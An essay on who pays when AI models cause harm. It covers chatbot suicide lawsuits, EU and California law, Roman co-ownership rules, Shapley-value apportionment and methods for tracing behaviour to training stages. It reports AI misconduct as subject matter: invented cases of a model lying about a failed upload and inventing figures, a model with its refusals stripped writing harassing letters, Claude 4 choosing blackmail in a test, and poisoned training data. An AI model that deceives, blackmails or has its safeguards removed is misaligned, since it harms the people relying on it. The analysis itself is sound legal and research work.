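The best-known lawsuit against an AI company further up the supply chain was brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer of Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that her son had become emotionally dependent on Character.AI's chatbots.

In May 2025 a federal judge allowed nearly all the claims to go ahead. At that stage, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the judge allowed the defective design claim, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged defects.

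The claim against Google relied on the law of component parts. American law generally holds a component's manufacturer liable if the component was defective, or if the manufacturer took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and so helped make the product defective. Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app or shown that Google had helped integrate one. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations that persuaded the judge otherwise, including that Google staff invented and first built the underlying model, that Google contributed technology to the app, and that it took a substantial part in integrating its models. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported Google's public reply that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

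All the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was right. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms.

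The ruling is therefore a weak precedent for suing an ordinary pretrainer, because Google had an unusually close connection with Character.AI. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before they left, and Google later rehired them and licensed their company's technology. A pretrainer that sells access to thousands of unrelated customers isn't involved in their products in this way.

The rule itself is useful, though, because it separates Case 1 from Case 2. In Case 2 the pretrainer supplied a faulty component. In Case 1 it supplied a sound one, and would be liable only if it took a substantial part in the fine-tuning. Running the customer's training job on its servers seems too little to count as a substantial part, but helping to choose the misleading letters probably would count.

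### The suits against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which began in San Francisco in August 2025, a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son to take his own life. In its answer, OpenAI points to mental illness that it says he already had. Similar claims were still before the court on 1 December 2026, when The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company.

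OpenAI pretrained, fine-tuned and deployed ChatGPT, so it can't blame another company for the model's behaviour. The dispute is about whether the product was defective, whether the company was careless and what caused each death. Judgments in these cases could clarify when a maker must pay, but not how to choose between several makers.

### Inferring carelessness from behaviour

Suing the maker for negligence is difficult because the victim has to prove what went wrong inside the company. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make this easier. If the victim shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should let the jury decide whether the maker was negligent, without requiring further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the maker would have to prove that it had taken reasonable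 care.

Courts already draw similar inferences from other accidents. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may conclude that someone in the warehouse was careless. To decide what counts as a malfunction, Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, whether it violates clear expectations of safety, or whether it contradicts what the developer intended.

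The proposal would save victims a lot of money. Few people outside the leading companies understand how those companies train their models, and many who do are former employees, may still own shares, or depend on the companies for access. A victim may struggle to find an expert willing to testify against one of these companies.

Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence to some purely financial losses, which it seldom covers now, by giving developers a duty to take care not to release models that commit fraud or similar wrongs. He relies partly on a case in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that the employee might do this. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even more closely connected to the wrong, because it made the AI agent and its disposition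 to misbehave, whereas the bank only hired someone.

This is a strong argument for making somebody in the chain answer, but it assumes that the company that made the agent also made the disposition. In Case 1 the pretrainer made most of the model but the fine-tuner made it dishonest, so the argument supports making the fine-tuner answer. The malfunction doctrine has the same limitation, since a lie about a failed upload suggests that some company was careless without showing which. If the pretrainer can show that its original model reports failures, a court should not infer that the pretrainer was careless.

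The victim must also prove that the carelessness caused her loss, for example that better testing would have prevented it. Weil thinks this is so hard to prove with AI models that he prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement. Some courts, for instance, presume that people would have followed a warning that a company failed to give. But the Georgia court held that the family's silence had not caused the injury to the boy on the houseboat, even though the dog's new owner testified that he would never have taken the dog if he had known about an earlier bite.

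The chain of liability may also begin before the developer. Ramakrishnan would allow claims against companies that supplied badly chosen training data and commercial testers that failed to do their job, at least if they were grossly careless. He suggests that non-profit safety testers should perhaps be immune. That seems wise, because few charities would test a dangerous model for free if they might have to pay damages for problems they missed.

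### Product law and Congress

Victims would not need to prove carelessness if courts treated models as products and applied the stricter parts of product law. The judge in Garcia's case called the chatbot a product, but according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly settled the question for software. He adds that product law covers only things a company sells or distributes commercially, so it would not apply if someone stole a model's weights, if a model caused harm while its developer was using it internally, or, in many cases, if the developer released the weights for free.

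The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law based on product liability principles. It was still a bill in 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

Members of Congress have since proposed other plans. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of the victims in the three cases had bought or used the model,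 so this would matter more to them than another right for customers.

Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or that another company caused the harm.

### A general model has many uses

Developers object that they cannot answer for every use of a general model. People use the same model to write poems, repair software and collect debts, and its maker can't foresee or supervise all these uses. The South Dakota court said much the same about dogs, since no seller can promise that a dog will never bite.

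Ramakrishnan makes this objection in economic terms. Suppose a new ability in a model causes 2 million euros of harm a year and brings benefits of 10 million, but most of the benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing. If the developer earns only 1 million from the ability and strict liability makes it pay for the harm, it loses 1 million and will withdraw an ability that leaves society 8 million better off. Under negligence, it can keep offering the ability as long as it takes reasonable care.

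This leaves victims to bear the losses that come with other people's benefits. The argument is also weaker when the developer could charge its users more. It is most persuasive for abilities such as finding security flaws in software, which protect many people who never pay for the model.

The objection also confuses how people choose to use a model with what the model tends to do by itself. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a programmer who teaches a young person to code. If the student later uses that skill for fraud, the teacher should not normally be liable. The same reasoning applies to Case 3, where someone removed the refusals and someone else used the result to harass people. It does not apply to Case 2, where the cold store asked for temperatures, an ordinary use, and the model made them up. A maker can find out whether its model fills gaps with invented numbers without foreseeing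 that a cold store would use it.

Strict liability could also make developers less careful about how they release models. A hosted service keeps records that can connect a model to an attack, while an open release leaves the victim with little evidence of which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer trying to avoid claims a reason to choose the open release, which is riskier. Under negligence, that choice could itself count as careless.

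He concedes that any form of liability discourages companies from looking for faults and publishing them, and concludes that regulators must require both in advance. He also accepts that strict liability might be justified if it covered only outrageous behaviour by a model. A similar limit would suit the fourth position. Makers would always be liable for a short list of serious faults, as Roman sellers were for runaways, and would be liable for other faults only if they were careless or dishonest.

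### The outcome in the three cases

We assume that makers and sellers are strictly liable to victims for faults present when they supplied the model, and that the law covers financial loss.

In Case 1, the pretrainer supplied an honest model, so it owes nothing. The fine-tuner sold a dishonest assistant, so it owes the client 180,000 euros. If sellers were liable only for faults they knew about, the client would get nothing.

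In Case 2, the model had the tendency from the start. The pretrainer owes the wholesaler 180,000 euros, and so does the fine-tuner if it resold the model. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a jury could infer carelessness from the invented readings, but might not.

In Case 3, the pretrainer's model would have refused to write the letters, so the pretrainer owes nothing. The fine-tuner is liable for the version it supplied, but nobody can find the fine-tuner, so the shop recovers nothing.

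## All answer to the victim and then divide the loss

If only one party is liable, the victim has to find it and hope it can pay. In Case 3, the fine-tuner who removed the refusals has vanished, so the shop gets nothing under a rule that holds only makers or modifiers liable. The fifth position, joint and several liability, avoids this by letting the victim claim the whole loss from any of the three companies.

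Many laws already contain a modest version of this rule, which covers only companies that are liable on some other ground, such as negligence. A stronger version would cover any company that trained or deployed the model. It protects victims better, but it can make a company pay for a harm it did nothing to cause. In both versions the companies still have to divide the loss, and there are several ways to do it.

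### Owners who shared a slave

According to Ulpian in *The Digest or Pandects*, someone harmed by a slave or an animal with several owners could sue any one of them for the full amount. If the other owners refused to surrender the slave, the owner who was sued had to pay in full and then recover the others' shares when they divided their common property.

If only one owner had known about the wrong, the victim could sue him for full damages or sue one of the others, who could still choose surrender.

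If the victim sues the ignorant owner first and receives a slave worth very little, Paul thinks it would be unjust to release the owner who knew. The victim can therefore sue that owner too, for the damages that the slave's value does not cover. Suppose the damages are 180 gold coins and the slave, whom the two owners hold in equal shares, is worth 30. The victim gets the slave from the ignorant owner and 150 coins from the owner who knew.

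Knowledge also affected how the owners divided the loss afterwards. Paul writes that an owner who had paid double damages for a theft he did not know about could claim single damages from the co-owner who knew. An owner who had known could claim nothing, because his own conduct had earned him the penalty. In another passage, however, Paul allows him part of the slave's value, presumably because his payment saved the slave from surrender. In the example, he would get 15 coins from his co-owner rather than 90.

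This would work well between AI companies if one of them had hidden a fault. Suppose the pretrainer in Case 2 had known that its model invented figures. The wholesaler could claim from the cold store, which could pass the whole loss on to the pretrainer. The Roman texts help less when nobody knew and everybody was a little careless, which is probably more common with AI.

### Several attackers and one death

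Another passage concerns several men who beat a slave to death. If the owner can show whose blow killed the slave, that man is liable for the killing. If nobody can tell, Julian holds that they are all liable. Ulpian adds that when several people throw down a beam and it crushes a slave, they are all liable too.

The victim of an AI model may likewise be able to prove that three companies were careless, but not whose carelessness taught the model to lie. Under Julian's rule her claim would still succeed. However, each of Julian's attackers had struck the slave, and Julian did not make bystanders pay. The fine-tuner in Case 2, which taught the model some vocabulary and did not change its bad habit, looks more like a bystander. The text therefore supports only the modest version of the fifth position.

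Under Roman law, payment by one attacker did not release the others, because the claim was meant to punish each man for what he had done. If three men killed a slave worth 100 coins, the owner could apparently collect 300, whereas modern law compensates the victim only once.

### Several firms under the European directive

The new Product Liability Directive requires joint and several liability where two or more firms are liable for the same damage (Article 12). Under Article 14, the firm that pays can claim from the others, but each country's law determines how they divide the loss.

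A general model built into another company's product counts as a component. If the model is defective and makes the product defective, the pretrainer is liable alongside that company. The pretrainer is not liable if it proves that the fault came from the product's design or from the other company's instructions to it. If a maker has no base in the EU, its importer and its authorised representative there are liable too, so a European harmed by a Chinese or American model does not have to sue abroad.

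A deployer that only uses a model is usually not on the directive's list of liable firms. But its carelessness doesn't reduce what the victim can claim, because under Article 13 a liable firm owes the full amount even if a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. Only fault on the victim's own side can reduce the claim. Suppose a model injures a patient, and a court finds the pretrainer 80 per cent responsible and the hospital that used the model 20 per cent. The patient can recover everything from the pretrainer, which must rely on national law to get 20 per cent back from the hospital.

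The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which might include the altered weights in Case 3. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want a new law, while a leading centre-right member thinks the AI Act is enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in your house, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison fits ChatGPT, which one company trains and runs, but it fits less well when three companies have each changed how a model behaves.

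### "Developed, modified, or used"

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). These verbs match the pretrainer, the fine-tuner and the deployer almost exactly. In a letter on the University of San Diego's website (2025), supporters say this clarifies what even the bill's opponents agreed the law should be.

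AB 316 removes one defence but does not itself make anyone liable. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, existing law requires people to pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so the victim still has to prove carelessness. AB 316 also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

In Case 1, the pretrainer could not tell a Californian court that the model decided to lie by itself. It could say that the fine-tuner's letters had taught the model to lie. The fine-tuner could reply that the bookkeeping firm should have looked for a receipt. The client might face three defendants who each blame the other two. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole loss from any company she had proved liable and leave the companies to divide it among themselves, but AB 316 does not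 itself give her that right.

### Indemnities between companies

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's liability. A pretrainer could put one in its licence, requiring any fine-tuner who uses the model to repay whatever the pretrainer ends up owing to victims. In the earlier example, a court sets the shares of pretrainer, fine-tuner and deployer at 50, 30 and 20 per cent of 180,000 euros. The clause would raise the fine-tuner's part from 54,000 to 144,000 euros.

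A contract between the companies binds only those that agreed to it. The victim can still claim her full loss from the pretrainer, and Article 15 of the directive prevents any contract from limiting what a firm owes her under the directive. The contract therefore protects the pretrainer only to the extent that the fine-tuner can pay. If the fine-tuner has just 60,000 euros, the pretrainer pays the victim 180,000, recovers 60,000 from the fine-tuner and 36,000 from the deployer, and bears the other 84,000 itself.

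Licences for open weights often disclaim all liability instead. A disclaimer might defeat a claim by the debt collector in Case 3, who accepted the licence, but it should not affect the shop, which never accepted it.

Large companies tend to write the contract terms, so indemnities may push losses onto small ones. Under Article 12(2) of the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to claim from that firm if the software proves defective. But the small firm has to negotiate for this, and the manufacturer may have no reason to agree.

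### Equal shares and shares by fault

The simplest way to divide a loss is equally. Three companies would each pay 60,000 of the 180,000 euros. A court needs no evidence for this, but the shares depend on how many companies there are. If the fine-tuner splits its work between two subsidiaries, there are four companies, and the pretrainer's share falls to 45,000 euros although nobody has behaved differently.

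Courts more often divide the loss by comparative fault, giving each party a percentage based on how badly it behaved and how much it contributed to the harm. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses an English example. A bank employee whose leg was weak from childhood polio tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt. The hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sued the hospital trust for its share, so she already had her money while the two argued over who should bear the loss.

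In 2001 the Court of Appeal put the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to bear all of the first sum, because the hospital trust had no part in the fall. It also had to bear 25 per cent of the second, because the victim would not have needed treatment without the fall. The bank's share came to about £81,950 and the trust's to about £84,000.

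The same approach would suit an AI model whose harm builds up in stages. Suppose the client in Case 1 lost 60,000 euros when the deadline passed, and another 120,000 because the bookkeeping firm ignored a letter from the tax office. The fine-tuner would bear the 60,000 and part of the 120,000. Under the English court's percentages, each company would pay 90,000.

In a French preface to the paper by Ferey and Dehez, Bruno Deffains explains that under French law, the division of loss also depends on both fault and causal role. If nobody was at fault, the parties divide the loss by causal role, or equally if that is impossible. This matters for AI because strict liability may make several companies pay even if none was careless.

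### The Shapley value

Percentages such as 25 and 75 are flexible, but it is hard to justify choosing them over 35 and 65. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, propose a more systematic method based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide what a group produces together. For liability, the method starts from what would have happened if only some of the parties had been careless.

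Suppose a model schedules deliveries for a warehouse, and its repeated mistakes spoil a farmer's fruit. The pretrainer skipped a test, the fine-tuner used sloppy examples and the deployer ignored complaints. If all three had been careful, the farmer would have lost nothing. The table shows her loss, in thousands of euros, for every other combination of careful and careless parties.

| Who is careless | Total loss | Extra loss from this combination | Pretrainer pays | Fine-tuner pays | Deployer pays |
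|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrainer | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Fine-tuner | 20 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| Deployer | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Pretrainer and fine-tuner | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Pretrainer and deployer | 30 | 20 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Fine-tuner and deployer | 40 | 20 | – | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 180 | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| **Shapley share** | | **180** | **66.7** | **76.7** | **36.7** |

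If the pretrainer and the fine-tuner are careless but the deployer is not, the farmer loses 90,000. The pretrainer's carelessness would have cost her 10,000 by itself, and the fine-tuner's 20,000. The other 60,000 is lost only because both were careless, so they split it equally. A careless deployer causes no loss by itself, but it increases the loss from the others' mistakes and pays for that.

Another way to reach the same result is to imagine the companies becoming careless one after another, and to record how much each one adds to the loss. Three companies can do this in six different orders. The pretrainer adds 10, 10, 70, 140, 30 or 140, depending on the order, and

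(10 + 10 + 70 + 140 + 30 + 140) / 6 = 66.7.

A court might prefer the simpler approach of charging each company what the farmer would have saved if that company had been careful. That would be 140,000 for the pretrainer, 150,000 for the fine-tuner and 90,000 for the deployer. These add up to 380,000, more than twice the loss, because each company pays the full amount of any loss it helped to cause. For example, the 60,000 is counted twice, and the 50,000 is counted three times because it took all three companies to cause it.

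The same question can also give too small a total. If two attackers each strike a fatal blow, each can truthfully say that the slave would have died anyway, so neither would pay. The Shapley value divides the loss equally between them.

Ferey and Dehez prefer the Shapley value for several reasons. The shares always add up to the loss. Two parties that make the same difference pay the same, and a party's share depends only on the difference it makes. For similar reasons, *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* recommends the Shapley value for dividing damages between companies that fix prices together.

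Dehez and Ferey also suggest that, in any fair division, a company should pay at least the loss it would have caused alone and at most the loss its own care would have prevented. In the farmer's case, the pretrainer should pay between 10,000 and 140,000 euros, the fine-tuner between 20,000 and 150,000, and the deployer at most 90,000. These limits give a judge wide discretion, and even equal shares satisfy them here. They can't be met for the two attackers, since each would have caused the whole loss alone and they can't both pay for all of it.

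A judge who thinks one company behaved worse than the others can give its fault more weight. If the deployer deliberately ignored the complaints and the judge counts its fault double, it bears two thirds of any loss it shares with one other company, and half of the loss that could not have happened without all three. Its share rises from 36,700 to 51,700 euros, while the pretrainer's falls to 59,200 and the fine-tuner's to 69,200. Ferey and Dehez show that the English court's shares of 25 and 75 per cent fit this weighted version.

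The main drawback is the amount of information a court needs. It needs seven numbers if three companies are involved and 31 if there are five, nearly all of them about events that never happened. These are hard to estimate for a real model, even with full access to it. Judges are therefore more likely to use the method to check their percentages than to calculate every share.

### Why the comparison is with a careful pretrainer

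The figures in the table compare a careless pretrainer with a careful one. A court could instead ask what would have happened if the pretrainer had never existed. In every case there would have been no model and therefore no loss, which makes the pretrainer a cause of everything the model does.

Suppose only the fine-tuner is careless and the farmer loses 20,000 euros. If we compare what the pretrainer did with what a careful pretrainer would have done, it made no difference to the loss and owes nothing. If we instead compare it with having no pretrainer at all, it was as necessary to the loss as the fine-tuner, so under the Shapley value each pays 10,000, even though the pretrainer took every reasonable step to prevent the mistake.

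A 1932 American case illustrates the more sensible comparison. A boy lost his balance on a high bridge and, as he fell, grabbed an electric wire that a power company had negligently left exposed, and it killed him. Ferey and Dehez explain that the court greatly reduced what the company owed because the fall would have injured him badly even if the company had been careful. The court compared his death with what would have happened if the wires had been safe, rather than if the town had had no electricity.

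Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even though it was careful, so the court should compare the actual model with one that lacks the fault, instead of comparing the company with a careful one.

### Blame does not have to add up

The shares have to total 180,000 euros because that is what the victim lost. Some philosophers think blame has no such fixed total. On their view, how far someone is responsible for a harm depends on how much they contributed to it, how freely they acted and what they could foresee, so a person's blame doesn't shrink merely because somebody else behaved badly too. They use the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that blame is a fixed amount and each extra culprit leaves less for the others.

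Each of the two attackers who struck fatal blows is as much to blame as if he had attacked alone. If the slave had instead been so strong that it took both blows to kill him, each attacker would have supplied only part of the cause, so perhaps each would be less responsible for the death. But the same would be true if a falling roof tile, rather than a second attacker, had done the rest of the damage. The attacker is less responsible because he contributed less, whether or not someone else is to blame for the rest.

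A company that pays 37 per cent of the damages is therefore not necessarily 37 per cent to blame. Two companies that concealed the same fault may both be fully to blame and still have to split one bill. The difference between blame and compensation also helps explain the Roman rule on attackers. Each man paid in full because the payment was a punishment, and punishing one man did not release the others.

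### When one company pays for the rest

The usual complaint about joint liability is that victims sue whoever has the most money. A pretrainer worth billions might pay for an entire loss to which it contributed 5 per cent, because the fine-tuner has disappeared and the deployer is bankrupt. In the farmer's case, the fine-tuner would pay more than its fair share if it were the only company with any money. It would pay 180,000 euros, although its own care would have saved only 150,000 euros' worth of fruit.

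This is unfair to the fine-tuner, but making the farmer bear the missing shares would be worse, because she did nothing wrong. Deffains explains that French law lets victims claim the full amount from one party to protect them from another's insolvency. Companies can also choose their business partners and ask for proof of insurance, while the farmer had no say in who trained the model. This argument is weaker for a pretrainer that releases its weights, since it cannot choose who downloads them, though the pretrainer did choose to release them.

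Some American states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault passes a threshold. This protects companies that contributed little. But if five companies were each 20 per cent at fault and none passed the threshold, the victim would have to collect from all five, and would lose a fifth of her compensation for each one that was bankrupt.

If one company's share cannot be recovered, the fairest solution is for the remaining companies to divide it in proportion to their own shares. If the deployer in the farmer's case cannot pay its 36,700 euros, for example, the pretrainer's total rises to about 83,700 and the fine-tuner's to 96,300. If every liable company is insolvent, Article 8(5) of the directive allows countries to compensate victims from a fund, preferably without using public money.

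Joint liability is harder to defend when only one company caused the harm and nobody knows which. Deffains points out that dividing a loss of 100 equally between two such defendants must be wrong, since the innocent one pays 50 too much and the guilty one 50 too little. American courts have sometimes divided losses by market share when several manufacturers sold the same harmful product. That would help little here, because a company's sales don't show whether its training taught a model to lie. Julian's rule seems better because only those who struck a blow have to pay, so a company that can prove it was careful would owe nothing.

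### The outcome in the three cases

Assume the stronger version, with the companies dividing the loss by the Shapley value and comparing the model with one that lacks the fault.

In Case 1, the client can claim 180,000 euros from any of the three companies. The fine-tuner ultimately bears the whole loss, provided the bookkeeping firm had no reason to check.

In Case 2, the wholesaler can also claim from any of them. Both the model's tendency and the ban on blanks were necessary for the loss, so the pretrainer and the cold store bear 90,000 each.

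In Case 3, the shop can claim from the debt collector or the pretrainer. The collector and the fine-tuner should bear 90,000 each, but nobody can find the fine-tuner, so the collector bears the whole loss. If the collector is bankrupt, the pretrainer pays, even though its model was safe. Under the modest version, the pretrainer would owe nothing and the shop would bear the loss.

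## Whether a behaviour can be traced to one stage of training

In the three invented cases, the source of the harmful behaviour is known, but a real court would have to find it. If liability falls on whoever changed the behaviour or whoever made the model, the victim loses unless someone can show when the behaviour began. Under joint liability, she doesn't need that proof, but the companies still need it to divide the loss.

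Even a company that does everything itself can struggle to trace a behaviour to one stage of training. OpenAI says its goblins appeared gradually, unlike ordinary faults, which show up as a sudden change in a test score and point to a particular cause.

Researchers can now estimate quite accurately what each stage of training contributed to a small model, but it is not yet known whether they can do so for the largest models. A test that takes less compute, and is practical today, is to repeat the harmful request on the model as it was before fine-tuning. However, this test can miss a fault that the model already had, which could lead people to clear the pretrainer wrongly.

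### Skipping a stage

The most direct way to measure a training stage's effect is to retrain the model without that stage and compare the two versions, but for a leading model this would cost far more than most claims are worth. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect by this comparison and estimates it without retraining.

Let x be an output, such as the false report in Case 1. Let θ be the model's final weights, and θ₋S the weights it would have had if training had skipped stage S. Let γ measure how strongly the model tends to produce x, for example by the logarithm of its probability. The effect of the stage is

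τ(S) = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋S).

If the result is positive, the stage made the output more likely.

The method measures how far each update (a small adjustment to the weights) in the stage moved the weights, then calculates how much of that shift remains after the later updates. Suppose a model has only one weight, and an update moves it by 0.5. If every later update undoes a tenth of the remaining shift, 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.17 is left after ten updates. If a shift of 1 raises γ by 2, the update's estimated effect is about 0.35. Adding up these estimates for every update in the stage gives the stage's estimated effect. In a model with many weights, a matrix replaces the 0.9, because a shift in one weight changes how later updates move the others. Experts need to calculate the remaining shifts only once to use them for any complaint about the same model.

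### Why early stages are hardest to assess

The method assumes that later updates would have changed a shift in the same way as they did in the actual training run. Without the stage, training would have taken a different path, so this assumption is always slightly wrong, and the errors compound with each update. If each later update enlarges a shift by 12 per cent but the method estimates 10 per cent, the true shift is 1.2 times the estimate after ten updates and six times the estimate after a hundred.

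Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error:

|τ(S) − τ̂(S)| ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛR).

Here τ̂(S) is the estimate, and D is the total size of the stage's updates when they happened. R is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. The learning rate η sets how large a step each update takes, Λ measures how unstable the training is, and L depends on how unevenly the model responds to changes in its weights.

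Since R is in the exponent, the limit is much higher for early stages. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end of training, and about 22,000 for one that began 5,000 updates before. Doubling D quadruples the limit. Pretraining usually has the highest limit because it is the earliest stage and normally the largest. The actual error may be far below the limit, so a high limit is a reason to doubt an estimate but doesn't measure how wrong it is.

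### Checking the estimates against retraining

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues retrained small models with a stage left out and compared the results with their estimates. In one experiment they removed every 4 from a set of handwritten digits, then put a single 4 back at the thirtieth update. The method correctly identified that update as the one that helped the model recognise 4s. It also showed that the update had made the model slightly worse at recognising 9s, which look similar. Across all the tests on digits, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results averaged 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

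They also trained models for other tasks in three successive stages, with these correlations:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in face images | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Recognising toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Recognising enlarged hearts in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The results for the face images fit the theory, since the estimates improve with each stage, but the results for the X-rays don't, because the last stage has the worst estimate.

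Another experiment came closer to what a court would want. A model that learns to recognise toxic comments may wrongly treat words such as "Christian" as a sign of toxicity. The researchers divided the training into ten stages and scored each one for its contribution to this habit. The model relied less on such words when they retrained it without the three highest-scoring stages, and more when they left out the two stages with negative scores. The method can therefore trace a bad habit to particular stages of training, at least when someone already knows which habit to look for.

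These correlations are of limited use to a court because they show whether the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but not whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect, but a judge dividing 180,000 euros needs to know the sizes. The tests also don't show whether the method could trace a behaviour to pretraining, as Case 2 would require, because the models for faces, comments and X-rays had all been pretrained before the experiments began. The three stages were further training.

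The models were small, too. In the tests of running costs, the largest language model had 410 million weights, and training changed only the 788,000 weights in an adapter. The method also assumes a simpler training procedure than most companies use. Nearly all modern models are trained with AdamW, an algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied related methods that trace the effect of single examples. When they took AdamW into account, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one learning rate. For the larger Llama 3.2-1B, it reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried but only 0.28 at the highest.

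Finally, the method works less well when harmful data are spread out. Zhang and colleagues planted poisoned images in the training data of an image classifier. The method clearly identified the poisoned batches when only some batches contained poison, but it could barely tell batches apart when every one contained a little. This should matter less when one company supplied all the harmful data, because its whole stage might still stand out, and more when the pretrainer and the fine-tuner both used some.

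### What a stage's effect leaves out

To divide a loss, it is better to ask what would have happened without a particular part of the pretraining data than without any pretraining. Skipping all of pretraining would amount to supposing that the pretrainer had never existed, which is a poor basis for dividing the loss. The method allows the narrower comparison because S can be any set of updates, but somebody has to know which updates to choose.

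If a harm required both pretraining and fine-tuning, the method would count it twice, so a court would still need something like the Shapley value to divide the loss.

Behaviour is harder to trace when a training stage fails to remove a fault. Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 model had chosen blackmail in a test scenario. It now mainly blames gaps in its safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. It had also considered whether its training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, or whether a bad habit had spread from other training. Skipping the safety training would presumably not have prevented the blackmail, so the formula above would give a zero or even negative effect for the stage that Anthropic considers inadequate.

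If two companies had split this work, the pretrainer would have supplied the tendency and the fine-tuner would have failed to correct it. Whether the fine-tuner should pay depends on whether it had a duty to correct the tendency, which can't be determined by measurement. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as "definitive evidence of individual fault", partly because a stage may reflect other people's earlier choices.

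### Replaying the request on the original model

Hacker and Holweg propose a test that takes far fewer resources: keeping a copy of the original model and giving it the request that led to the harm. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of runs, only the company that modified it would be liable. If it does, the original provider would be liable, and if both companies contributed, they may be jointly liable.

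This needs no records of the training, and it works well in two of the cases. In Case 1, the original model reports the failed upload. In Case 3, the shop's own expert could download the original weights and show that the model refuses to write the letters.

In Case 2, the result depends on how the expert runs the test. Hacker and Holweg suggest that providers test their models in a generic environment with standard benchmarks. Suppose the model has to complete 1,000 tables that each lack a number, and invents one this many times:

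| Model | Blanks allowed | Blanks forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 600 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 600 |

An expert who tests the original under standard conditions, with blanks allowed, finds one invented number in 1,000. The cold store's system, which forbids blanks, invents 600. By the formula for dividing a loss between a model's earlier and later trainers, the later companies would bear

(600 − 1) / 600 = 99.8 per cent

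of the loss, and the pretrainer would owe 300 of the 180,000 euros. But if the expert forbids blanks in both tests, the two models behave identically. The fine-tuner added nothing, and the pretrainer's model had the tendency all along.

A fair replay therefore has to include everything the model received at the time, such as the deployer's instructions, the documents and the error messages from other software. Even rewording the request could change the result. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which adding redundant words made a model's answers much worse.

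The expert also has to repeat the test enough times. If the original model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs, an expert who does 300 runs has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74). The expert would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

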